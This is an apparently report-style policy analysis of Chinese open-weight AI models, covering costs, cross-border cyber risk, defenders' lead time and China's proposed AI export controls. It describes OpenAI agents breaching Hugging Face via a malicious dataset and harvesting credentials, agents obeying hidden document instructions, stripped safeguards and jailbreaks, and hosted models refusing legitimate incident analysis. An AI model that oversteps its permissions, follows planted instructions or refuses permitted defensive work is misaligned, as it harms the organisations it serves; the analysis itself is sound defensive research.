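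The administration could also add developers to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign companies on it. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a government panel approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, says a listing would effectively block Americans from using a laboratory's technology without a licence. Zhipu's case suggests otherwise, because the company is on the list and Americans can still download its GLM models. A listing would still make payments, technical support and joint work legally riskier.

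Cursor told the House committees that it would explore moving away from Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Switching would be easier for Cursor than for most firms, because its new owner, SpaceX, makes the Grok models.

### A worked cost comparison

Suppose a Western company wants an assistant that answers employees' questions from internal documents. It expects to process 2 billion tokens of input and 200 million of output a month. In February 2026, Anthropic's list prices for Claude Opus 4.6 were $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. At those prices, a year's use costs

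12 × (2,000 × $5 + 200 × $25) = $180,000.

The company could instead rent two servers with eight AI chips each and run a Chinese open model that fits on one server, keeping the other for busy periods and breakdowns. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the servers cost about $420,000 a year. An engineer to run them costs another $200,000. The company also budgets $150,000 for filters, logging and security tests, which it must repeat for each new version. It budgets $50,000 to test the American service, which comes with more safeguards.

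A Western host offers a cheaper way to use the Chinese model. The table assumes a discount of 80 per cent from the American price, within the 60 to 90 per cent range that OpenRouter's employee described.

| Annual cost | American service | Chinese model, Western host | Chinese model, own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use or servers | $180,000 | $36,000 | $420,000 |
| Engineer | None extra | None extra | $200,000 |
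| Safeguards and testing | $50,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | $230,000 | $186,000 | $770,000 |
| Total at ten times the use, with four servers | $1,850,000 | $510,000 | $1,190,000 |

At the lower volume, an 80 per cent discount on tokens cuts the total bill by only 19 per cent. If the Chinese model needed twice as many tokens for the same work, the saving would shrink to $8,000. The House committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, but even that gap would only reduce the cost of the hosted Chinese option to $156,000, because safeguards make up most of the bill. Uren notes that the committees didn't estimate the cost of self-hosting.

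The company's own servers would cost more than three times as much as the American service. They would break even at four times the expected use, if two servers could handle that load. With less use, the company would be paying extra for control over its data, which may be worth it for a hospital or a law firm. Kimi K3 would cost even more, at about $1.7 million a year for the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends, assuming the same rate.

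On these figures, this company should stay with the American service, because a saving of $44,000 wouldn't cover one forced change of model or one lost government contract. At ten times the use, a Western host would save the company $1.34 million a year, enough to justify serious testing and a replacement plan. Before signing, the company should put current quotes into the table and measure how many tokens each model needs for its documents.

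### Signs that the choice was wrong

A firm should decide before launch what would make it restrict or replace the model. Useful warning signs include:

- Network logs show traffic to an address the firm didn't approve, or a supplier can't say which model its product uses.
- The hosted model's answers change on a fixed set of test questions when nobody has announced an update.
- Scanners find more flaws in code for particular customers, places or political subjects than in otherwise identical code.
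- An agent follows instructions hidden in a document, or uses a permission its task didn't require.
- The developer changes its licence or misses releases, and the installed version starts to lose customers.
- Staff time spent on filters, repairs and questions from customers' auditors uses up the saving.

A firm should disconnect the system at once if it finds unexplained traffic or a hijacked agent. The other signs usually leave time to compare a replacement, provided the firm has kept one tested and ready.

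### The case for and against a blanket ban

Supporters of a ban cite Huawei as a precedent. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned about the company's telecoms equipment, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House committees expect Chinese AI to be harder to remove, because people can copy, alter and rename a model until nobody knows where it came from. CNAS adds that widespread use gives Beijing leverage and spreads security weaknesses and the party's views abroad, even without any action by Beijing.

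The comparison with Huawei works well for dependence on a Chinese supplier but less well for control. A telecoms supplier keeps servicing and updating its equipment, whereas a model's developer has no connection to weights on a customer's isolated server. A ban on all use would cover both that server and an app that sends prompts to China, although the main documented data risk applies only to the app.

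A ban would also be costly and hard to enforce. The House committees themselves found that no American open-weight model matches the price and performance the market demands, despite Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam. Firms that complied would pay more, while someone who had renamed a downloaded copy might never be caught. Criminals would keep their copies, and defenders would need an exemption to study the same models. Although CNAS is alarmed, the six measures it recommends include faster government assessments, security advisories and testing standards for cloud companies, but not a general ban.

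The evidence supports barring Chinese-hosted services from government work and from any system that holds sensitive data. It also supports requiring vendors to disclose the base model, since buyers can't check a model they don't know they're using. Banning Chinese weights that run under a Western firm's control would need stronger proof, such as a demonstrated backdoor or repeated failures that the firm's own safeguards couldn't contain. Governments that want fewer firms to depend on Chinese models would probably achieve more by helping to fund a competitive open alternative, as both Uren and the House committees recommend.

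## How open-weight release carries risk across borders

A Western firm that uses no Chinese models can still be attacked by someone who does. In October 2026, CrowdStrike's researchers said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). The victims had no say in whether DeepSeek published its models, so any harm the release added is a cross-border externality. But the hackers might have managed the same attacks with other tools, so the number of countries doesn't show how much harm the release added.

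### Who bears the costs and gets the benefits

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses control over who uses them, as UK AISI points out, and a licence is a poor substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

The safeguards inside the model are also easy to remove. A team led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI was able to tamper with all 21 popular open models it tested, according to the university's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. Thousands of copies without safeguards already circulate, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which further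 training for harmless purposes damaged a model's safety training, and standard tests often missed the damage.

If the developer later repairs a safeguard, it can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. People usually install security updates for ordinary software because the updates protect them. A better safeguard protects other people from the user, so the users it is most meant to restrain have a reason to keep the old copy.

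The developer bears little of the resulting harm. A victim abroad would have to find out which model the attacker used, then persuade a court to hold its developer responsible for a stranger's crime. But the developer also misses much of the benefit. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier open model at around $200 million, and the developer can't charge people who download it. Moonshot has tried to recover more by seeking a share of the revenue that other firms earn from hosting its models, and Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.8, according to Tech Policy Press. Because both the harm and the benefit fall largely on other people, the externality argument alone can't establish whether companies publish too many models or too few.

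### What one release adds

Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Suppose that 200 criminal groups could use a new open model, and that each could break into three small companies a year with it. That makes 600 break-ins. If each group could already manage two with older open models, the release adds at most 200. If 150 of the groups could already manage three by jailbreaking an American chatbot, it adds only 50:

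extra break-ins = groups that gain × extra break-ins per group = 50 × 1 = 50.

These numbers are invented, but the comparison should include jailbreaking. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chairs, found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

The risk also depends on attackers' skills and equipment. An engineer at Zhipu told the Jamestown Foundation that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little for Chinese national security, because few people have the computers to run them at a threatening scale. The United States has enough computers, but it already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for Kimi K3, which needs at least 64 chips, though a criminal could rent them. It is weaker for smaller models and for victims outside China, since a gang can ruin a small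 company without being able to threaten a state.

When Moonshot published K3's weights in July, anyone could already download GLM-5.2. K3 went further than GLM-5.2 in UK AISI's simulated network attack, so its release probably gave attackers extra help against small, poorly defended networks. It probably added little help for attacks on browsers, because neither model could fully exploit any of the browser flaws in ExploitBench.

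Moonshot has since adopted its own marginal-risk rule. ChinaTechNews reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But that frontier includes models the public cannot use, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is available only to selected organisations. Moonshot could therefore publish an equally capable model without extending the frontier, and criminals would have that capability for the first time. The rule should compare a new model with what attackers can already get.

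Marginal risk has another weakness as a measure when companies release models often. If each of five releases raises attackers' success by 10 per cent over the previous one, each may look acceptable, but together they raise it by 61 per cent (1.1^5 = 1.61). Analysts should therefore also compare each model with those available on a fixed date, such as a year earlier.

### The defenders' window

When a dangerous ability first appears in a restricted model, defenders have roughly four to seven months before an open model matches it, judging by the gap UK AISI measured.

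Suppose a developer discovers its new model can write working attacks on widely used software. It keeps the model private but lets selected organisations use it to search their own systems for flaws. One of them, a software company, finds 1,000 flaws and each month fixes a fifth of those that remain.

| Month | Who can use the ability | What the company can do | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer and selected organisations | Find flaws and repair the most exposed systems first | 1,000 |
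| 2 | The same | Send repairs to customers; prepare a model it can run itself | 640 |
| 4 | Anyone, for short tasks, if an open model catches up early | Watch for more frequent attacks; disconnect what it can't repair | 410 |
| 7 | Anyone, for long attacks too | Assume that less skilled attackers can attempt whole intrusions | 210 |

A company that gets access two months late still has 640 flaws at month four and about 330 at month seven, so early access is very valuable. But the company can't make customers install its repairs, and some old equipment will never get any. It also can't test its defences against an open model that doesn't exist yet, or know when one will arrive. Once the weights are released, nobody can give defenders more time by withdrawing the model.

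The window before the open model's release also helps some defenders more than others. A bank in Jakarta or a hospital in Chengdu without access to the restricted model has to prepare in the same time without that tool. TC260's Framework 3.0 raises the concern that uneven AI development will upset the balance of cybersecurity capabilities between countries and organisations. The open model may be the first strong tool these defenders can use, but attackers get it on the same day.

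Information about vulnerabilities may not reach other countries either. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that Z.ai removed its public list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found and said future findings would appear in state databases. Foreign defenders may have lost little, since Z.ai had said the list contained only flaws that were already public, but they now depend on Chinese authorities for later findings.

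Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became much better at hacking in April 2026, and a gap of four to seven months suggested that open models would catch up between August and November. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, warned that open models could soon have similar abilities (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). K3 fell well short in July. But in November, Colville reported in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that Moonshot's newest model scored only a few points below Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, on an important hacking benchmark.

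Moonshot had planned to publish the weights of that model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 4 November, about seven months after the April jump. One benchmark can't show that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos in a full attack, so government testers should check whether it does. Until they have, companies would be wise to plan as if the window that opened in April has closed.

### Did GLM-5.2 nearly match Mythos?

GLM-5.2 came out about two months after Mythos Preview, and some coverage could easily have persuaded readers that it had nearly caught up within weeks. Machine Heart's *Hugging Face Funds 6‑Hour Free Compute for GLM‑5.2* put it within 1 to 4 per cent of the top closed models on benchmarks. Shen's *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) described models like it as rapidly closing the gap.

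UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched only models from February or earlier at hacking, before Mythos Preview's large jump. Small differences on general benchmarks can easily hide a gap like this. Elon Musk praised GLM-5.2 but evidently didn't think China had reached the level of Anthropic's Fable models, since he guessed it could do so by early 2027.

Qian objects in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that commentators keep describing China as "catching up" although evaluations consistently show its models months behind. Both descriptions can be true, since the gap in hacking ability has narrowed without closing. The useful figure for defenders is the number of months they have left, which "nearly matched" leaves out.

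### What people gain from open weights

The best evidence for open models comes from OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. They left a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face's staff first sent the log to leading models through commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the services blocked the requests because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, which kept the attack data and credentials inside the company. The model helped them reconstruct the timeline, trace which credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from decoys, in hours instead of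 days.

Hugging Face attributes the detection of the attack to an AI-assisted monitoring system and mentions GLM-5.2 only for the later analysis. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) slightly overstated the model's role by writing that the company also used it to detect the attack.

*When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter by an advocate of open models, argues that the incident reversed the usual story because a closed model caused the attack, other closed models failed to help, and an open model helped. That is accurate for this incident. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own servers. It said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The company hosts open models and so has an interest in them, but its account is consistent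 with the blocked requests in Moonshot's coding benchmark.

GLM-5.2 is useful to intruders too, because it will handle attack code. An American developer could meet much of the defenders' need by giving verified security teams a less restricted service, but a small organisation might not have applied for access before it discovers an intrusion. Using a hosted service would also mean sending the stolen credentials outside the organisation.

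Low prices also help both defenders and attackers. On tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On the tasks shared by Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Opus cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost 28 cents. A small charity could afford to have V4 Pro check its website for flaws, but a criminal could also afford to have it check thousands of websites.

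Open models are also easier to study. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that they increase transparency, let many people test for weaknesses and make the market less concentrated. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own work on understanding what happens inside a model, is impossible without the weights.

For countries without a frontier developer, a free model is often the only realistic starting point. Singapore built its national model, Sea-Lion, on Qwen, and Japan's publicly supported Rakuten AI 3.0 turned out to use DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Poorer countries can take the same route. The Jamestown Foundation reports quick uptake in Africa and Latin America, and Meinhardt and colleagues note that efficient open models suit places with few resources.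 The largest models are harder to use there because the hardware can cost millions of dollars.

China expects to gain influence in return for releasing open models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) treats cheap, capable open models as a foundation of China's AI diplomacy. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards and norms too. Beijing could later restrict new models or technical help, but it couldn't take back the copies those countries already have. This makes a dangerous model worse, but it also protects ordinary users if a supplier decides to cut them off.

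### The debate in China

The Wire China reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he called for AI to be secure and controllable, and for better measures against loss of control. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher writing for Tech Policy Press, concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance these aims. He notes that Xi's phrase for open source appeared in a 2017 government plan, before today's chatbots existed, so it is weak evidence of a promise to publish the strongest models. TC260 is similarly undecided in Framework 3.0, where it criticises closed models for being opaque and open ones because not every copy can be repaired.

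Chinese supporters of open weights also cite sovereignty. A Chinese bank or ministry that holds the weights can run a model offline, and no supplier, not even a Chinese one, can cut it off. Gu Lingyun of Peking University described open weights in these terms at a court round table in May 2026, but also worried that nobody can trace the copies after people modify them.

At the same meeting, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

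- Developers would file basic and general-purpose open technology with regulators.
- Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Developers would normally keep core national security technology closed, or open it only within strict limits.

Huang Li, another scholar, would instead ban the release of any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. The difference should matter to foreign governments because Chen's scheme protects what is valuable to China, so a model could be dangerous to a foreign hospital and still fall into a lower tier. Huang's ban is closer to what other countries need, but the part about computer flaws is too broad because, taken literally, it would cover GLM-5.2 and almost every good coding model.

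None of these proposals is law. The commerce ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and the standards body has begun drafting rules for releasing and reusing open models. The October export proposal would restrict some models, but Concordia AI calls it "not the end of open weight".

Some companies have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model, and that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of Hy4 before releasing it in November. Safety may not be the only reason. Moonshot's technicians told a visitor that its researchers favoured open release while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

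### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop open releases, because the state already watches the platforms dissidents would have to use to organise. He thinks a serious cyberattack, or a demonstration that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, is more likely to do so. Even then, officials might require developers to remove dangerous training data instead of banning open releases.

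Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, also expects a major security incident to be decisive. She thinks China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would cut off foreign access to new models without sharing what had happened. If she is right, foreign defenders would lose that access when they most needed to know what the existing models could do.

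Some Chinese experts told Webster that the United States will probably encounter any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to stop a similar Chinese release. This is sensible as long as the Americans notice the danger and announce it, and Chinese officials act before the weights are released. Relying on this becomes riskier as the gap between American and Chinese models narrows. A ten-month lead might allow time for an investigation and a new rule, but four months probably wouldn't.

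### Staged release, testing and thresholds

Staged release is the easiest of the three remedies to introduce. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3's weights in August. In the earlier example, one extra month would cut the software company's remaining flaws from 410 to about 330. The delay helps only if someone uses it to repair systems, and it protects against a dangerous model only if the developer is willing to cancel the last stage.

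Testing a model before its weights are published can give the company a reason to cancel publication. With K3, British and American testers had less than two weeks between the launch and the publication of the weights, and Moonshot published a day early even though the testers had found weak safeguards. Tests would be more useful before the launch, when the company has made fewer promises to customers. Testers should also examine a copy with its safeguards removed, because all 21 models in the Waterloo study were vulnerable to tampering.

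Developers can try to remove a dangerous ability from a model instead of adding safeguards against its use. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, but if the score Colville reports holds up, the model was still good at hacking, perhaps because it kept its general coding skill. UK AISI says no current method guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributors from UK AISI and Hugging Face, also treats managing these risks as an unsolved problem.

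A capability threshold is a test result, set in advance, that would stop publication. For hacking, a developer could agree to withhold the weights if a copy without safeguards completes a realistic network attack much more often than any existing open-weight model. It would review the decision once defenders had fixed the flaws the model could exploit. This threshold would have allowed many earlier open releases, but K3 would have been a difficult case because it succeeded in one of ten attempts, and ten attempts are too few to establish a rate. Testers would need perhaps 50 or 100, which is affordable at the prices UK AISI reported for open models.

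Özcan and colleagues point out that one company's threshold has limited effect, because another company can publish what the first considers too dangerous. Beijing could solve this problem among Chinese developers by making the same tests compulsory for all of them before they publish weights anywhere. It couldn't stop an American or European company from publishing a model that had failed those tests.

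## Export controls on models, chips and model access

Until October 2026, a Chinese developer could publish its strongest model abroad without telling the commerce ministry. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 items to China's catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need a licence to export. Twenty-three of the items concern AI, and the others concern biomedicine and solar power. These additions are still proposals, but the announcement also created a registration duty that took effect immediately.

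| | Draft catalogue | Interim registration |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Proposal; comments closed on 15 November 2026 | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| Effect on AI | Would ban exports of 6 technologies and require licences for 17 | Exporters must register before exporting any of the 23 |
| Power to refuse | Yes | None; registration is a filing, not an approval |
| Duration | Until the ministries revise the catalogue again | Until the revised catalogue takes effect |

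Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign person or company take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. According to the ministry's answers to reporters, reproduced by IT之家, exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is listed, and must also register exports they had started but not finished by 16 October.

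The form covers the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value, according to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). It also covers exports made without a contract, which according to ChinaTalk may refer to open releases and to code that a company shares with its own foreign offices. No earlier revision of the catalogue came with an interim register. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing added one because it wants better data before it decides what to license.

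DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state broadcaster's social media account cited in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). Registration evidently needn't take long, but neither company needed a licence, so their experience is little guide to how long getting one would take.

The ministries had apparently not finalised the catalogue by early December. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), which appeared after the comment period, still described the additions as proposed. The previous two revisions took about twelve and six months from draft to final text, so a wait until spring 2027 or later would be normal. Companies may get no notice before the final version takes effect, as the July 2025 revision took effect on the day it was published,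 according to IP March's *China Revised Catalogue Of Technologies Prohibited Or Restricted From Export Again* (2025).

A separate announcement on 30 November imposes export controls on some legged robots and their software from 29 December, as Lianhe Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制* (2026) reports. It doesn't finalise any of the AI entries in Announcement 48.

### Three tests for a frontier model

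The entry that matters most to foreign users would require a licence to export the core technology of the most advanced large models. This includes the weights, key checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods for training or running a model more efficiently. A model needs to meet only one of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations).
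- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten when the company exports it.

No released Chinese model is thought to meet the compute test. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. President Biden's 2023 order on AI and California's 2025 law use the same threshold.

The size test covers more models. Epoch counts four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi and Meituan have models near or above 1 trillion, so their next models could exceed 2 trillion. A developer could also avoid the test by stopping at 1.9 trillion.

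The ranking test is the vaguest. It can use overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't name the organisations whose rankings count. A fairly small model could qualify because it is popular. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, led OpenRouter's usage ranking in October. But a new model has no users when it is first published, so the usage measure would mainly affect models that had already attracted customers through a hosted service. Under the safety measure, a developer could need a licence because its model was among the world's ten safest.

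Accounts differ on which models these tests cover. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the American law firm Akin, treats models trained on such data as a separate group, and two other law firms read the draft the same way. On the law firms' reading, a model could need a licence because of its size alone.

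### Classifying a large model

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a model on 30 trillion tokens and hasn't yet published it. Like Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active per token. It has a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the parameters into groups and uses only a few groups for each token.

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. The total is therefore

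6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about a sixth of the compute threshold. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the company would have to train the same model on about 175 trillion tokens. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active for every token, training on the same data would take 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 4.3 times the threshold. Chinese developers favour mixture-of-experts designs, partly because they are short of chips, so a compute test alone would miss most of their largest models.

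The model exceeds the size threshold by 400 billion parameters, so the company would need a licence to export its core technology regardless of how the model ranks.

### Four routes abroad

The commerce ministry mainly considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. It can therefore reach four different conclusions about the same model, as the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

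| Route | What leaves China | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Service hosted in China | Answers to customers' prompts | Outside the controls on large models |
| The company's own servers overseas | The weights, though the company keeps control of them | An export; may qualify for automatic licensing |
| Licence to a foreign client | The weights, which the client can run itself | An export that needs an ordinary licence |
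| Open release | The weights, to anyone who wants them | An export; automatic licensing proposed |

The company needs no export licence to let foreign customers use its hosted model through an app, a website or an API, but it would still have to follow the rules on personal data and cybersecurity. Sending those customers model files or technical documents might count as an export.

Putting the model on the company's own servers in Singapore, for example, would count as an export even if no other company had access to the weights. The ministry says that automatic licensing can apply where risks are "relatively controllable", and gives a company's own overseas cloud as an example. It is less certain whether automatic licensing can apply to a rented foreign cloud. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that moving the weights abroad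 needs its own legal analysis even when users there get only a hosted service. The uncertainty matters to Z.ai, which already sells through Amazon Web Services.

Licensing technology to a foreign client is the slowest route. Under the existing procedure for restricted technologies, the company must apply for a letter of intent before starting serious negotiations, and officials have 30 working days to decide. After signing the contract, it applies for an export licence, which takes up to another 15 working days (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, 2026). The two reviews can take nine weeks in total, not counting the negotiations. A company can't avoid this procedure by keeping the intellectual property in China, because the client would still gain the use of the technology.

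Open release should be much quicker, although it gives every potential client the weights at once. The ministry promises that a company will in effect be able to export as soon as it reports. But China has never had automatic licences for technology, and the ministries haven't published the procedure or said who qualifies. Colville points out that automatic licences for imported goods, which China has used since 2004, usually take ten working days. A wait that long would hardly affect the capability lag, but the effect could be large if officials were able to ask questions and restart the waiting period.

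The draft also excludes AI technology that is already in the public domain, for example through open release or an academic paper. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its weights have been public since July, so a foreign company could keep copying and hosting them. The exclusion wouldn't cover the first release of the hypothetical 2.4-trillion-parameter model, because its weights wouldn't yet be public. This gives developers a reason to publish large models before the catalogue takes effect.

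Some software releases are hard to classify. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently. It isn't a model, but the draft covers methods for running models faster, and DeepInfer supports the model that led OpenRouter's ranking. Colville thinks one could argue that such a release would need a licence if officials accept OpenRouter as a ranking body.

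A lightweight version that runs on a customer's phone or laptop would be outside the controls, but nobody has defined "lightweight". A Western firm negotiating for a large unpublished model should therefore ask for hosted access first, and for the weights to be delivered only if a licence is granted. A firm that relies on weights already published should keep its own verified copy.

### Cyber tools and sensitive training data

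Technology covered by the six prohibited AI entries would not be licensed automatically. Some entries cover AI that can write malicious code, change it to avoid detection and adapt its attacks, provided the AI meets set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville's summary also lists escaping from sandboxes and self-replication, two of the dangers that Chinese safety researchers test for. Technology for finding software flaws with AI would need a licence rather than be banned, presumably because defenders use it too.

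It is unclear whether the prohibition covers general-purpose models. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack, but Moonshot didn't build it as an attack tool. If officials applied the prohibition to any model with enough hacking ability, it would work as a capability threshold for open release, and developers would have to test models' hacking ability before publishing weights. If they applied it only to specialised tools, developers could export a general-purpose model with the same ability under an automatic licence. Moonshot and Tencent have both reduced the hacking ability of recent models, perhaps in case officials adopt the stricter reading, or perhaps because of pressure from Washington after K3.

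Two other entries depend on a model's training data. The first would ban a company from exporting a model that it trained on China's "core data" and provides as a service. Core data is information whose leak could do especially serious harm to political security, the economy or public order. The second would require an export licence for models trained on "important data", a lower grade. Both would apply even if the data stayed in China, because the concern is that the weights retain some information from it.

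This entry doesn't cover a model trained on important data if the data was lawfully public. It also doesn't cover a model if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data, the company took security measures, the model doesn't reproduce the data, and the data didn't substantially improve the model's ability to develop core technologies in the field concerned. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 30 billion tokens, or roughly 300,000 books. The percentage limit therefore allows large models to be trained on a lot of important data, so the other conditions matter more. The exclusion applies only to this entry, so the 2.4-trillion-parameter model would still need a licence because of its size.

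The draft would likewise require an export licence for agents that exceed set levels in planning, using tools or working together, and ban the export of agents meant mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Other restricted entries cover chip design, computing clusters with more than 10,000 AI chips, voice recognition, and translation of Chinese and minority languages.

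### Manus and foreign ownership

A foreign company can also obtain technology by buying the company that owns it. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it. According to ChinaTalk, China's commerce ministry reviewed the deal, the planning ministry then led a security review, and the companies had to reverse the purchase.

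The interim rules now require registration when a foreign person or company becomes the owner or "actual controller" of technology in China. ChinaTalk thinks this turns the Manus decision into a general rule, and that once the catalogue is final, a similar deal would need an export licence even if the start-up had already moved abroad. The claim about licences is less certain, because the rule covers technology in China and a start-up may have moved all its technology out years earlier. But if the start-up transferred ownership of listed technology to its new Singapore company after 16 October, that transfer would require registration.

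At present, registering such a deal would inform the ministry but not let it refuse, so Beijing would still have to use its investment review to block a sale. The rule doesn't apply to a minority investor that gains neither ownership nor control. National Law Review notes that the announcement doesn't define "actual controller" or deal with the contractual structures through which many foreign investors hold Chinese technology companies. Foreign investors should settle these points before they agree on a price, because they may need a licence to sell the start-up later.

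### Safety, leverage or intellectual property

The commerce ministry gives safety as its first reason for the controls. It says that AI that writes malicious code could harm China and other countries if terrorists or criminals obtained it, and that the controls will keep AI under human control. This explains the cyber entries well but the frontier-model entry poorly, since parameter counts measure a model's size, not whether it would refuse to help an attacker. None of the published conditions for automatic licensing requires a safety test. The rules also make it easier to give a model to everyone than to one identified client, which a ministry chiefly worried about misuse would be unlikely to do.

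Protecting intellectual property explains that difference better. A foreign client that pays for an unpublished model may also get training methods and engineering help, which companies keep private even when they publish weights. The rules on ownership, chip design and computing clusters also protect commercial knowledge. ChinaTalk groups these entries with the frontier-model entry and quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping connected intellectual property with national security. But this doesn't fully explain why hosted services are exempt, since a foreign rival could train its own model on a Chinese service's answers.

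Others see the draft as a source of leverage over the United States. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, says that Washington controls hardware but Beijing now has leverage of its own in AI applications and manufacturing. Earlier Chinese controls offer precedents. China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business, and slow licensing of rare earths disrupted foreign manufacturers in 2025. The ministry has also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China proposed. This would reward governments for joining.

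Global Times denies that China is building barriers and says most AI technology could still be exported freely. That is true under the current draft, which gives Beijing little leverage for now because open releases should get licences automatically. Colville makes a more persuasive version of the leverage argument. He expects the ministries to start by monitoring exports, but thinks the system would let them delay, block or redirect releases later.

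The frontier-model entry is probably mostly about protecting intellectual property, and the cyber entries mostly about safety. The controls could still give China leverage, even if that was not their purpose. The first refusals will help show how the ministry is using them. If it holds up a model after a bad hacking test, that would support the safety explanation, while a sudden slowdown in approvals during a trade dispute would support the leverage explanation. Either would also affect the debate in China about how open its models should be.

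### American chip controls

The United States has mostly tried to control the hardware. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the terms several times. Nvidia designed weaker chips, including the H20, to stay within the limits. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the American government would receive a quarter of the revenue.

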